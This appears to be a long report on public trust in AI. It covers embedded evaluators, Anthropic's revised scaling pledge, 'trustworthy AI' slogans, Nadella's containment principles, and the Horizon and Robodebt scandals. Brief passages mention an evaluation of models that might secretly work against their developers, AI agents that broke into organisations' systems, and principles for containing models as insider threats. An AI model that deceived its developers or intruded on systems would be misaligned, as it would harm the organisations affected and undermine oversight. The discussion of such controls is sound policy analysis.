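At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. An auditor hired on time might start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. A federal task force created on 4 October will report on the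 risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by around the beginning of February, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Voluntary commitments can be an uncertain basis for trust. In 2023, the Biden administration persuaded leading AI companies to make voluntary commitments on safety. After Trump won the 2024 election, reporters asked 16 signatories whether they would keep them, and only some said explicitly that they would, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. The others may have kept theirs too, but nobody could make them answer the question.

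### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. These "embedded evaluators" could solve the problem of hidden faults, because they could watch models in training and talk to the people who build them.

Anthropic went further in October, when it gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the access that its own risk assessment teams have. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticise publicly without revealing what they cover.

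Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish its findings. If Anthropic could block an unfavourable report, a favourable one would be weaker evidence, because the public might never have seen an unfavourable one.

Independence also depends on money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. Anthropic pays directly for the evaluation by Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is large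 enough to survive without Anthropic, but it has an obvious reason to keep a valuable partner happy. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Even an evaluator that takes no money depends on the company for access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and that as late as 5 October both were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Unlike a tax inspector, an evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not be invited back.

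METR has published findings unfavourable to Anthropic. In May 2026, it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI's effect on the pace of AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey it cited was too small and too coarse to show much about the risk (METR, 2026). In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier and said that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

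These are good reasons to take METR's favourable findings seriously, because a company can fail its reviews. They show less about the consequences of failing. METR can embarrass a company, which may matter to one about to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was in November. It cannot fine the company or stop it from training a model.

Readers also have to take much of the November assessment on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let the evaluators state their main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and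 could give other companies "a roadmap" for speeding up. Someone worried about safety might share the second concern. He also said that this assessment began before the promise of embedded evaluators and was separate from it.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November, it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will place a team of six inside the company for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, while Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own tests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they are not getting the employee-level access Altman promised. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

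Apollo's terms deal sensibly with confidential information, a common problem. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove such information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important that Apollo cannot establish independently, it can publish the claim only if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so, and readers would at least know that something had been left out.

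These evaluators all examine the companies that build the most advanced models, not the offices that use them. If the benefits office used an agent built on one of those models, a favourable report from METR would be some evidence that the model does not deceive its developers. It would not be evidence that the office reads Welsh payslips correctly or repays people promptly.

### A pledge that its maker can revise

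Anthropic's best-known safety promise was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. The company promised to pause developing more powerful models if it did not have adequate safeguards for them. In February 2026, it replaced the policy with a version that dropped this pledge. Under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if it stopped while less careful companies continued.

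That is a serious reason, because if the most careful of three racing companies drops out, the other two will keep racing. But the original pledge was meant for situations in which pausing would be hard, and competition is the main reason pausing is hard. People who had relied on the pledge learned that it did not hold in some of the situations where they most needed it.

A company's pledge to pause can influence its smaller decisions even if it can revise the pledge, because revising it has consequences. Journalists write critical articles, employees may leave, and customers may wonder which promise will go next. If these consequences would cost a company £50 million, a company that would rather continue would still keep its pledge if a pause cost £30 million, but would revise it if a pause cost £200 million. The pledge makes no difference if the company would have paused anyway, and it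 is likely to fail when the decision is a large one.

Anthropic did at least revise its pledge openly. A company that kept the old wording and quietly ignored it would have misled everyone who relied on it. On Hawley's account, trust depends on commitments, so an honest revision lets people adjust their trust before the company lets them down. But the revision doesn't help people who want protection from the risk itself, whatever the company has promised.

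Outsiders with good access can dispute Anthropic's reading of its new policy, but the company has the final word on whether the policy's conditions apply. After METR's November assessment, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that a threshold in Anthropic's policy for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research appeared to have been crossed already, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy.

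The public has more reason to trust a promise when its maker can't withdraw it alone. The director of the benefits office could promise on its website that a caseworker will review every flag within five days, then delete the promise when the office gets busy. If a statute set the same deadline, she would have to persuade the legislature to change it. Until then, a claimant whose flag was still unreviewed after five days could take her to court.

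## How are slogans of trust used to justify deference, and do they succeed?

A trust slogan is a short public assurance that a system or institution deserves trust, made without saying what it should be trusted to do or on what evidence. An example is the line "We use trustworthy AI" on the benefits office's website. A claimant can do much less with that line than with a statute that gives the office five days to review a flag, because he can go to court if the office misses the deadline.

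Officials use such slogans as premises in arguments for deference. The press officer tells the claimant that the office uses trustworthy AI, so he should accept that the stop was fair. The director tells a journalist that the system will save money only if the public trusts it, so critics should stop frightening people. Both arguments appear, in more careful language, in government declarations and company speeches.

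### From the 2019 guidelines to the Dublin Declaration

Freiman could not find out who coined "trustworthy AI", but he credits its early popularity to the European expert group, which published draft guidelines in December 2018 and the final version in 2019. Kara's essay for the Institute for Ethics in AI in Munich summarises what such frameworks require. AI should be lawful, ethical and technically robust, which means following principles such as safety, fairness and privacy. These demands apply to the people who build and use AI, not the public. But the guidelines were voluntary, so companies could ignore them without breaking any rule.

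Governments then took up the phrase and tied it more closely to the public's attitude. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the countries agreed that AI should be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". They also welcomed efforts to "foster public trust and confidence in AI systems to fully realise their potential". So they wanted the public to trust AI systems as well as wanting the systems to be trustworthy, but they did not add that people should withhold trust until the systems deserve it.

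The meaning of "trustworthy" also became less clear. A statement from the 2025 Paris summit, published by the Council of the EU, expresses the hope that AI will be "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". If "trustworthy" means lawful, ethical and robust, it seems to add little to the rest of that list.

On 14 October 2026, the Irish government presented the Dublin Declaration on Trustworthy, Safe and Sovereign Artificial Intelligence at a summit in Dublin. Infobae's *Irlanda impulsa una hoja de ruta europea para una IA segura* (2026) reports that several EU member states backed the declaration, which has six lines of action. The signatories want to cooperate on AI safety and governance, invest in training, research and infrastructure, help innovative companies grow, and make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. They also want to work with "trusted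 partners" so that AI respects democratic values and helps build trust among citizens.

UA.News' *Dublin declaration on developing sovereign AI in the EU presented* describes these as "political commitments", which usually means that no court can enforce them. Voters could still check the promises of investment against later budgets. The hope for citizens' trust is much vaguer, because the six lines, as Infobae reports them, set no standard that a system has to meet before citizens should trust it.

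Ireland's main interest in hosting the summit was economic. According to the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU's *International AI Summit*, the theme was "Harnessing AI to Revolutionise Europe's Competitiveness". The summit also reflected Ireland's commitment to "adopting ethical and trusted AI", a phrase that uses "trusted" rather than "trustworthy".

Some later statements were more careful. InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026) reports that António Costa, the president of the European Council, said after a meeting of EU leaders in November that clear oversight was a precondition for citizens' trust in AI. Oversight is at least something people can look for. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) opens with the benefits of adopting "reliable AI systems". Philosophers such as Ryan prefer the word "reliable",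 but it is no more informative than "trustworthy" when no task or success rate is given.

### Fifteen properties in one word

In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched papers from AIES and FAccT, two leading AI ethics conferences, for the word "trustworthiness". They found it in 241 papers and kept 43 for analysis. They aimed to exclude, among others, papers that discussed the need for trustworthy AI without defining, measuring or modelling it.

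They also collected the properties that earlier work treated as parts of trustworthiness. The table compares two of their lists with Kara's and with one from a draft report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as given in ANSI's *A Matter of Trust* (2021).

| List | Properties |
|---|---|
| EU and US frameworks, according to Kara | Safety, fairness, privacy, transparency, explainability, accountability |
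| NIST draft | Accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability, privacy |
| Research on AI systems, according to Mehrotra and colleagues | Reliability, robustness, safety, interpretability, explainability, fairness, transparency, accountability |
| A survey of language models, according to Mehrotra and colleagues | Reliability, safety, fairness, resistance to misuse, explainability, adherence to social norms, robustness |

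Together the lists contain fifteen properties, although some, such as explainability and interpretability, overlap. Only safety and explainability are on all four lists. Accountability, which matters greatly to a claimant whose rent money has stopped, is not on the list for language models.

Mehrotra and colleagues add that some researchers use "trustworthiness" for a quality of a system and others for a quality that people perceive in it. They call trustworthiness "a contested concept shaped by those with the power to define it". The benefits office could therefore choose a list of properties on which its system scores well and, by that list's standards, truthfully call the system trustworthy.

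The philosopher Karoline Reinhardt has criticised this vagueness. As Kara puts her point, "trustworthiness" becomes a "conceptual sponge" that absorbs every good intention. The word also hides conflicts between those intentions, because the office can describe the result as trustworthy whichever way it decides. For example, to check that its system treats nationalities alike, the office has to record claimants' nationalities, which some would rather keep private. If it publishes what triggers a flag, honest claimants can defend themselves better, but fraudsters can also avoid the triggers.

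A word can cover many properties and still be useful. "Healthy" is an example, because a doctor who calls a patient healthy can show the patient's blood pressure and test results if asked. The trouble with "trustworthy AI" is that people who use the phrase seldom have to show evidence for it.

### The argument from a trusted institution

The press officer's argument to the claimant has three premises:

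1. The benefits office is a trusted institution.
2. The office vouches for its fraud-detection system.
3. People should accept the outputs of a system that a trusted institution vouches for.

The claimant should therefore accept the flag on his claim.

The first premise is only about the public's attitude, and trust can be misplaced, as it was when patients trusted the fraudulent psychiatrist Zholia Alemi. The argument can succeed only if the office is trustworthy.

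It also has to be trustworthy in the right respect. The office might pay rent on time and keep bank statements private for decades without employing anyone who can evaluate a neural network. If it bought the system on the strength of the vendor's own figures, its reputation for paying rent is not evidence about the software. Consumers often make this distinction. The researcher Os Keyes and two colleagues interviewed trans people about voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri. Keyes reports in *Standard Evasions*, an essay in the online magazine Real Life, that these people expected the assistants to work but distrusted Amazon's and Apple's plans for their data.

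The third premise would still be faulty if the office were excellent at evaluating software, because the office's decision to rely on the system is about its own work and doesn't oblige the claimant to rely on it too. Darwall objects to Raz on similar grounds, arguing that a neighbour's financial skill gives her no right to be obeyed.

"Accept" is ambiguous here as well. It could mean that the claimant should put up with the stop until an appeal, believe the flag is right, or not complain. The law may require the first, whether or not the system is any good. Nothing in the argument supports the other two. The claimant usually knows whether he lied on the form, which neither the system nor the office can observe directly. Even if 95% of flags were right, an honest claimant would have good reason to think his was wrong.

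A similar argument is sound. If a body that is good at testing such systems has tested this one on recent claims like those it now handles, and found most of its flags sound, then someone with no better evidence has reason to expect that most of its flags are sound. People rely on medicines regulators in this way, and would be foolish not to. But this conclusion is about flags in general, so the claimant can still believe that the office is wrong about him, and appeal.

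### The argument from adoption

The director's argument is more common in policy:

1. AI will bring large benefits if people adopt it.
2. People will not adopt AI unless they trust it.
3. Governments should therefore raise people's trust in AI.

Niamh Smyth, Ireland's minister for AI, told the Dublin summit that adoption and trust need to go hand in hand, according to The Journal's *This week's snazzy AI event in the RDS was a Glastonbury*. She reasonably added that citizens need confidence that organisations are using AI responsibly. Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2026) had earlier described the technologies on its programme as "delivered responsibly to maintain public trust". In that phrase, responsibility is a means of keeping people's trust, so the same reasoning would favour an advertising campaign if it kept their trust for less money.

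The benefits also depend on which systems people adopt. Suppose half of the fraud-detection systems on sale are good, and an office gains £1 million from a good one and loses £1.5 million from a bad one, counting the harm to claimants. Offices can't tell the two apart, so on average half the buyers get a bad one.

| | Offices that buy | Good systems | Bad systems | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
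| At first | 40 | 20 | 20 | −£10 million |
| After a campaign to raise trust | 60 | 30 | 30 | −£15 million |
| After better systems, with no campaign | 40 | 32 | 8 | +£20 million |

The campaign increases adoption by half but makes the result worse. More adoption helps only if more than 60% of the systems are good, because below that share the expected loss from a purchase exceeds the expected gain. A minister who judged the two policies by adoption would choose the campaign.

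The second premise is false for many of the people whom AI affects most. Claimants do not adopt the system their benefits office uses, nor do employees adopt the software their company uses to track their work. Keyes writes that such people may be trapped rather than trusting. Their distrust will not stop these systems from spreading, so officials who care only about adoption have little reason to address that distrust.

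Wilson (2026), in the summary of a talk to philosophers, describes how enthusiasts could extend the argument. They assume that the principles of trustworthy AI are largely settled, and conclude that if companies build AI to those principles, scepticism about it is irrational and people who raise fears do their communities a disservice. Wilson rejects this reasoning, partly because it leaves no need to ask the communities what would make AI trustworthy for them. A sceptic could also accept every principle and doubt, often rightly, that a particular office follows them.

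A better version of the argument would start from the goal of adopting good systems. People have to be able to tell good systems from bad ones, so governments should improve the systems and publish evidence that people can check. *Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Starts With Institutional Reform* (Grant and Xu, 2021), written for the American Civil Liberties Union, similarly argues that institutions that want public trust in AI should become more trustworthy.

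### Measuring trust without asking whether it is deserved

Keyes's essay is about the NIST draft *Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (Stanton and Jensen, 2021). A presidential order had directed NIST to develop standards for trustworthy AI. NIST's guidance is often formally voluntary, but Keyes notes that it can become the rule in practice, as its standards for secure internet browsing did.

Stanton and Jensen make the argument from adoption and propose an equation for how much a user trusts an AI system. The equation combines the user's general readiness to trust AI with how trustworthy the system seems to that user. They write that showing a system meets its requirements "won't ensure widespread adoption of AI", because users decide whether to trust it. In a later passage quoted by JD Supra, they hope that research on trust will "enable use and acceptance of this promising technology by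 large parts of the population".

Keyes objects that the model treats distrust as a problem with users' perceptions. On that view, an engineer would need to change the system only if doing so changed how users saw it. The model also includes only one user and one system, so it leaves out the companies behind the system and what they want from it. Keyes argues that some systems are untrustworthy because they work, for instance when they are very good at extracting personal data.

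Parts of the draft justify this criticism. Stanton and Jensen infer from people's reliance on AI assistants that people consider them trustworthy to some degree, which does not follow if people have no choice. They also describe the user as "the human affected by the AI". In the benefits office, the caseworker uses the system and the claimant is affected by it, so a high trust score from caseworkers would not measure claimants' trust.

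But Keyes is too harsh in suggesting that NIST ignored whether AI deserves trust. Stanton and Jensen distinguish a system's technical trustworthiness from users' trust, and they meant their work to accompany research on building better systems. Studying perceptions separately is legitimate. But publishing the trust score without a measure of performance would be a mistake, because nobody could tell whether the score was too low or too high. NIST withdrew the draft in January 2023 without giving a reason in its notice.

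### The marketing charge and the case for the phrase

Thomas Metzinger drew a harsher conclusion from his experience in the European expert group. Freiman reports that Metzinger called trustworthy AI a "marketing narrative" that industry had made up to soothe its future customers. He thought that companies were using debates about ethics to make an investment strategy look good. He and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, wrote that the few ethicists among the group's 52 members had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

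Critics call this practice ethics washing, which means using the language of ethics to head off regulation while changing little. The EU nevertheless turned many of the guidelines' concerns into legal duties backed by fines, though it has postponed some of those duties. A phrase can end up in a law that industry dislikes even if industry favoured the phrase for commercial reasons. Metzinger himself called the group's work the best platform then available for the next phase of discussion. His charge fits the Dublin summit better, since its theme was competitiveness and its speakers included executives from companies that sell AI.

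There are also good reasons to use short assurances. Nobody can check every bridge, medicine and computer program for themselves, and a minister cannot recite test results in every speech. A phrase such as "approved for this use" saves people time if it refers to evidence that someone competent has examined.

Misplaced distrust also does harm. Suppose the benefits office introduces a second program, which finds claimants who are receiving too little and is nearly always right. People who remember the false fraud flags might refuse to let it read their files and so lose money they are owed. An honest campaign to explain how the program differs from the first would help them.

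A public promise also gives critics something to quote. Before the Dublin summit, Ireland's human rights commission (IHREC) urged the organisers, in the context of "trustworthy AI", to invite human rights experts as speakers and to promote discussion of effective regulation. It made the request in its *Letter to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment*. A department that had promised responsible AI would have found it awkward to object. But embarrassment was the only sanction available, and it works best when a promise is specific enough for everyone to see that it has been broken.

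Rieder, Simon and Wong, whom Freiman discusses, would keep the phrase "trustworthy AI" on demanding conditions. A system must be reliable, its limits must be monitored, and it must take account of the interests of its most vulnerable users. Its makers must also disclose how it works and what they stand to gain. Rieder, Simon and Wong oppose selling trustworthy AI as "a ready-made label or brand", and want the public to help decide what it requires.

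### From "trust it" to "assume it is compromised"

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, has argued both for trusting AI and for not trusting it. In 2024, he told an audience in London that "if you don't trust it, you're not going to use it", and that this would be bad for everyone. Moore reports in *If you don't trust it, you're not going to use it* that Nadella was presenting Microsoft's AI products at the time, including its assistant, Copilot.

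On 10 October 2026, Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella published an essay that treats AI models as possible insider threats, after AI agents from other companies had broken into several organisations' systems. "We must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start," he wrote, according to NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI*. He told companies not to rely on assurances from the developers who supply their models.

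NDTV Profit (2026) lists his seven principles. Companies should avoid depending on a single model, keep tamper-resistant records of what models do, test whole systems continuously, and control models' permissions from outside. They should also have systems audited independently, make sure a person can stop a model mid-task, and tell those affected when something goes wrong. A company that uses another firm's model stays responsible for what the model can reach.

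The two statements are compatible. In 2024 Nadella meant trust in the technology as a whole, and in 2026 he meant trust in the model inside it. A bank's customers can trust the bank because it does not trust any single employee with the keys to the vault. Nadella similarly concluded that the most trustworthy system would be the one that "enables us to trust the model the least".

Both statements also suit Microsoft. It sells Copilot, so it gains when people trust AI enough to use it. It also supplies models and infrastructure to other companies, so it could gain if they decided they needed several models and a separate layer of controls around them. This doesn't make Nadella's advice wrong, but a customer should apply it to Microsoft as well. A company that relies on one supplier for its records, permissions and off switch has moved its trust from the model to that supplier.

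Taken alone, "never trust the model" is a slogan too. It applies equally to a program that suggests film titles and an agent that can empty a bank account. Like blind trust, it doesn't depend on a model's ability, so it would stay the same if models became much better or much worse.

It makes more sense as a rule for designing systems. Engineers plan for a cable to snap without believing that it will. Suspicion can also help people find faults. Stanton and Jensen describe an experiment in which people saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to find the rule behind them. Most guessed "add two" and tried only sequences that fitted their guess, so they never learned that any increasing numbers would do. People whom the experimenters had put in a distrustful frame of mind were more likely to try sequences that broke their own rule. Testers need that habit, but a caseworker on her fortieth file needs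 to know which flags to doubt, and a general instruction to distrust them all does not tell her.

Nadella's essay is more than a slogan because a company can check whether it follows the essay's seven principles. However, the principles protect the company from its own model, not the people affected by how the company uses it. A benefits office, for example, could contain its system perfectly and still use it to stop honest claimants' rent money.

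### Four questions for any assurance

Anyone who hears a slogan of trust can ask who should trust whom, for what, and on what evidence. They can also ask whether the speaker would withdraw the assurance if the system failed. The benefits office's slogan gives none of this information, but the office could replace it with a statement that does.

| Question | "We use trustworthy AI" | A fuller assurance |
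|---|---|---|
| Who should trust whom? | Not stated | Claimants should trust the office, and the director answers for the system |
| For what? | Not stated | At least 90% of the flags that stop payments are sound |
| On what evidence? | Not stated | Outside investigators rechecked a random 500 of these flags in March and found 475 sound |
| Would the office withdraw it? | Not stated | If the share falls below 90%, no flag will stop a payment until the office has fixed the fault |

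The fuller assurance is harder to fit on a poster, and the office takes a risk by publishing it, because next year's investigators could prove it false. It still doesn't give a claimant any reason to accept a flag he knows is wrong. But someone who knows nothing about a claim could use it to judge how much weight a flag deserves, and a claimant's lawyer could use it against the office.

The last question is the hardest to answer from a promise alone. If the press officer would have published the same sentence whatever the investigators found, the sentence is hardly evidence of anything, like a label that nearly every system gets. An office will always say that it would have withdrawn a false assurance, so claimants can learn more from what it did the last time one of its systems failed.

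## What happened when public bodies insisted that their systems could be trusted?

The British Post Office kept vouching for its accounting system, Horizon, for ten years after journalists first reported that it might be faulty. In Australia and the Netherlands, government agencies' own lawyers warned that something was wrong, but the agencies kept demanding money from people who had received benefits. Amsterdam, by contrast, tested a model for checking welfare applications and dropped it when the results were poor.

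Neither Horizon nor the Australian scheme, Robodebt, used machine learning. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, and Robodebt's central calculation was simple division. The two cases can still show how officials and courts treat a computer's output when a powerful institution vouches for it and the person affected has to prove it wrong, but not how often AI systems make mistakes or how hard those mistakes are to find.

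### Horizon

Subpostmasters run local post office branches, mostly as self-employed business people. From 1999 the Post Office had them record their sales and cash on Horizon, a computer system from the technology company Fujitsu. At the end of each accounting period, a subpostmaster counted her cash and stock and compared the total with Horizon's figure. If she had less than Horizon showed, the Post Office told her that her contract required her to pay the difference.

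Some of these shortfalls did not exist. In 2015, for example, a worker for the branch at Dalmellington in Scotland entered a cash delivery of £8,000, and the screen froze. She kept pressing the key, and each time Horizon recorded another delivery. The four recorded deliveries totalled £32,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

The Post Office also investigated and prosecuted subpostmasters itself. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* reports that more than 700 branch managers were convicted between 1999 and 2015. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* puts the number at around 1,000, which seems to include cases brought by other prosecutors.

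The Post Office usually responded to complaints in public by saying that Horizon was "robust". It gave no error rate and did not say which errors the word ruled out. Many subpostmasters have said that when they rang the helpline about a shortfall, staff told them nobody else was having the problem. In 2010 a senior manager, Rod Ismay, wrote an internal report on the complaints. He later told the public inquiry that his managers had asked him only for reasons to have confidence in the system.

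Evidence against Horizon had existed for years by then. In 2003 an IT expert, Jason Coyne, examined records from a branch in Cleveleys for a court case and concluded that its equipment was defective. The Post Office settled the case on confidential terms. In May 2009 the trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters, according to its later article *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

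The Post Office then hired the forensic accountants Second Sight. In its interim report of July 2013, Second Sight said it had so far found no system-wide problems, a statement the Post Office repeated, but it also described two defects that had affected 76 branches. A week later a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence in its prosecutions had failed to tell the courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting, but it did not tell people already convicted why it had stopped. In 2015 it dismissed Second Sight and closed its mediation scheme for subpostmasters. Its top lawyer, Jane MacLeod, sent Computer Weekly what the magazine calls a threatening letter.

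When 555 claimants led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates sued the Post Office, one of the questions before the court was whether the Horizon software was "robust", according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*. The judge, Peter Fraser, answered separately for each version of the software in the High Court's *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), handed down on 16 December. He found that the original Horizon was not remotely robust, and that bugs in it could and did cause shortfalls in branch accounts. Fujitsu's staff could also change those accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied. He compared the Post Office's denials to claiming that the earth is flat.

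The Post Office's advisers had read a draft of the judgment. Their *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019), which the public inquiry later obtained, reports that the Post Office had "lost on virtually every point" except for a finding that the version of Horizon then in use was "relatively robust". The slogan was therefore roughly true of the software in use by 2019, but people had been sent to prison on evidence from earlier versions.

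### Who answered for Horizon

The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. He found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them, and he found that at least 59 had contemplated suicide. *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) notes that some people had to pay back only small sums while others went to prison, and that some died before they received compensation.

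Parliament quashed most of the convictions by a special law in 2024. The government had paid about £1,731 million to over 14,000 claimants by 30 September 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. That is an average of roughly £124,000 each. Taxpayers fund these payments, and according to Computer Weekly they also paid more than £100 million for the Post Office's attempt to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was at fault.

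Few individuals have been held to account so far. In late November 2026, Rowe reported that police were concentrating on 15 suspects and had interviewed 12 of them under caution. Police do not expect to have their files ready for charging decisions until late 2027 or early 2028. Williams had still not published the rest of his report in November 2026. MacLeod faces a disciplinary tribunal over her failure to give oral evidence to the inquiry, not over her work at the Post Office. Nigel Railton, the Post Office's chair, apologised without reservation in its response to the first volume and said that "lots of people made choices over two decades" (Post Office, 2025). That is accurate, and it helps explain why prosecutors need so long to show what any one person did.

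The Post Office has not entirely changed its habits either. Before Horizon, some branches used a standalone program called Capture. The first appeal against a conviction based on Capture has gone to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office is opposing it. An influential group told the Post Office in June that there was a "clear case" that these convictions were unsafe, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026).

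### The presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Until 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to prove that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed the section on the advice of the Law Commission, an official body that proposes legal reforms, just as the Post Office was installing Horizon.

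The case for the presumption is practical. Almost every document now passes through a computer, and trials would slow down if prosecutors had to call an engineer to vouch for each phone bill. Most computers also work properly most of the time.

But a court sees an unusual sample of a computer's output, the accounts that show a shortfall. Suppose 10,000 branches each produce 12 sets of accounts a year. In one set in a thousand, a bug creates a false shortfall, and in another one in a thousand, somebody has stolen money. The software makes no such error in 99.9% of the accounts. Yet 120 of the year's 240 shortfalls are false, so a court that presumed the computer was right would be wrong in half of those cases. The benefits office's fraud flags went wrong for the same reason, since fraud, like theft, is rare.

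Contrary evidence can rebut the presumption, and the Post Office and Fujitsu had plenty of it. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it blamed the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon's reliability and to disclose what it knew. A subpostmaster could have used the records of known errors to challenge the presumption, but without them she had only her own word. The Post Office therefore benefited under this rule from keeping the records to itself.

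Members of the House of Lords tried to change the legal presumption that computer evidence is reliable in 2026. In February, one called it "inaccurate, unsafe and far from future-proof", according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). In March, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed to abolish it. Under her proposal, courts could have admitted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, who had long campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House that France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. He added that criminal courts in those countries "have not ground to a halt".

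He also expected the minister to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases, instead of a new statute. Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment on 10 March. This left in place what Arbuthnot, in the same debate, called "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable", according to Parallel Parliament. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, met ten days later, and its *20 March 2026 minutes* (2026) record no discussion of computer evidence. The ministry's call for evidence on the presumption, which opened in January 2025, has closed. As of late 2026, the presumption still appears to be in force.

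New disclosure rules could help a great deal if they gave defendants access to error logs. Baroness Kidron asked in the March debate how someone harmed by a glitch could make their case without access to the system that produced the evidence. Her question is harder to answer for AI, because the makers of an opaque neural network may be unable to find a fault, whereas Fujitsu's engineers could find the one at Dalmellington once they looked. "Operating correctly" is also a poor standard for a system that estimates probabilities, because a face-matching program can run exactly as its makers intended and still pick out the wrong man.

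The Post Office's assurances mostly did not lead subpostmasters to defer to Horizon. Many never believed the system's figures, but paid because of their contracts or pleaded guilty to false accounting in the hope of avoiding a charge of theft. The assurances probably had more effect on ministers, members of Parliament and journalists, who had no figures of their own and could have intervened much earlier. The helpline may have done the most harm by telling subpostmasters that they were the only ones with shortfalls, because those who believed it had no reason to look for others.

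### Robodebt

Australia pays most working-age benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what a person earned in that fortnight. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began comparing the income people had reported with their annual income in tax records. When the two did not match, it asked the person to explain the difference. If they did not reply, or no longer had their payslips, the system divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

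That gives the right answer for someone who earned the same amount all year, but many people on benefits do not. For example, a student might work for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each, lose her job, and then claim benefits for the other 13 while earning nothing. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$200, the system would calculate that she was overpaid A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights and bill her for A$5,200, although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

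The law required the government to prove that a debt existed. In practice, Robodebt reversed this by raising the debt unless the recipient disproved it, sometimes with payslips from five or more years earlier. It also removed most of the human work. Officers had previously looked into about 20,000 mismatches a year, and at its height the scheme sent about that many letters in a week.

When complaints filled the newspapers around the new year of 2017, ministers insisted that the system was working. The government defended averaging as something the department had done for decades. The royal commission later found this defence misleading, because officials had previously used averages only in limited circumstances, not as the routine basis for a debt.

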